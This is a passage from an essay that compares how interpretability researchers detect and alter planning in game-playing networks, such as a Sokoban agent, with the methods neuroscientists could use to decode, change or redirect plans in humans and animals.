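The successes may also depend on the systems being easy to study. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the chess and Sokoban findings as task-specific and limited in how far ahead the networks look. Both networks process the board square by square, so researchers could guess where to find information about a move. Place cells give researchers a similar advantage when they study a rat in a maze, but nobody knows where in a person's brain to look for a plan such as getting out of debt.

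Even with full access to the Sokoban network, the researchers can't explain everything it does. For example, they don't know how it decides when to leave one box and start on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change its plan. So we shouldn't require a complete account of how people plan before we count them as searching.

### Reading a person's plan

Bush and colleagues note that their definition of planning resembles the one neuroscientists use, so the same steps should in principle apply to people.

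Researchers can already decode some candidates from human brains. Magnetoencephalography suits small tasks in which each step has its own picture, but it could not decode a route across a board, which the Sokoban probes can do. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find the source of their seizures, and some of these patients volunteer for experiments. The electrodes can record single neurons, but only a tiny fraction of the brain's billions, and doctors choose their positions for medical reasons. So even if researchers find only one candidate, the person may have considered others.

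It is easier to show that a plan comes before the action. An experimenter can present a problem, make the person wait before responding, and check whether the decoded plan gets closer to what the person then does. The wait would be a human version of the Sokoban network's extra thinking time, and current equipment is fast enough for this test. The main difficulty is that the person may decide in the first second and rehearse for the rest of the wait, so the experimenter would need problems that people solve only when they have longer to think.

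### Changing a person's plan

Nobody can yet rewrite a person's plan the way Bush and colleagues rewrote the network's. Magnetic pulses from outside the head and currents through implanted electrodes affect large numbers of neurons at once, and drugs are even less precise. Stimulation can disrupt a decision or push it in some direction, but it can't replace "take the stairs" with "use the ladder" without changing anything else.

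Experiments on animals come closer to the tests done on networks. The electric current that raised the value monkeys placed on a juice offer changed what they chose, though it altered an evaluation and not a plan. In mice, researchers can genetically modify neurons to respond to light and then activate selected cells with a laser. They could activate the cells that represent one arm of a maze and see whether the mouse goes there. They would also need to activate an equal number of unrelated cells as a control, because in the Sokoban network even random changes sometimes produced the intended route.

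Jenner's comparison is harder to repeat in any animal, because it requires running the same network on two boards that differ by one piece, then copying activity from one run into the other. A person who sees a puzzle twice remembers it the second time, and nobody can copy the activity of a group of neurons from one moment to another.

Experimenters can instead change what a person believes, for instance by misinforming Ruth about a queue. This is safe and easy, but it alters everything in her brain that responds to the news, so it can't show that a particular pattern of activity, such as a sequence of places that researchers had decoded beforehand, determined her route.

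### Giving a person a new goal

Changing the goal is much easier with people than with these networks. People only need an instruction, as when they were told to pick the worst item instead of the best.

Researchers could combine this with decoding. A person might plan a route between pictures, learn partway through that the destination has changed, and then wait before making the first move. If the decoded sequences shifted to the new destination during the wait, the result would parallel Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment, in which the rats' home well moved each day. If the sequences also covered routes that the person went on to reject, they would be harder to explain as rehearsal. A person might still produce such sequences while choosing by some other means, as many of the language models did with their rhymes. Researchers could rule that out only by altering the brain activity.
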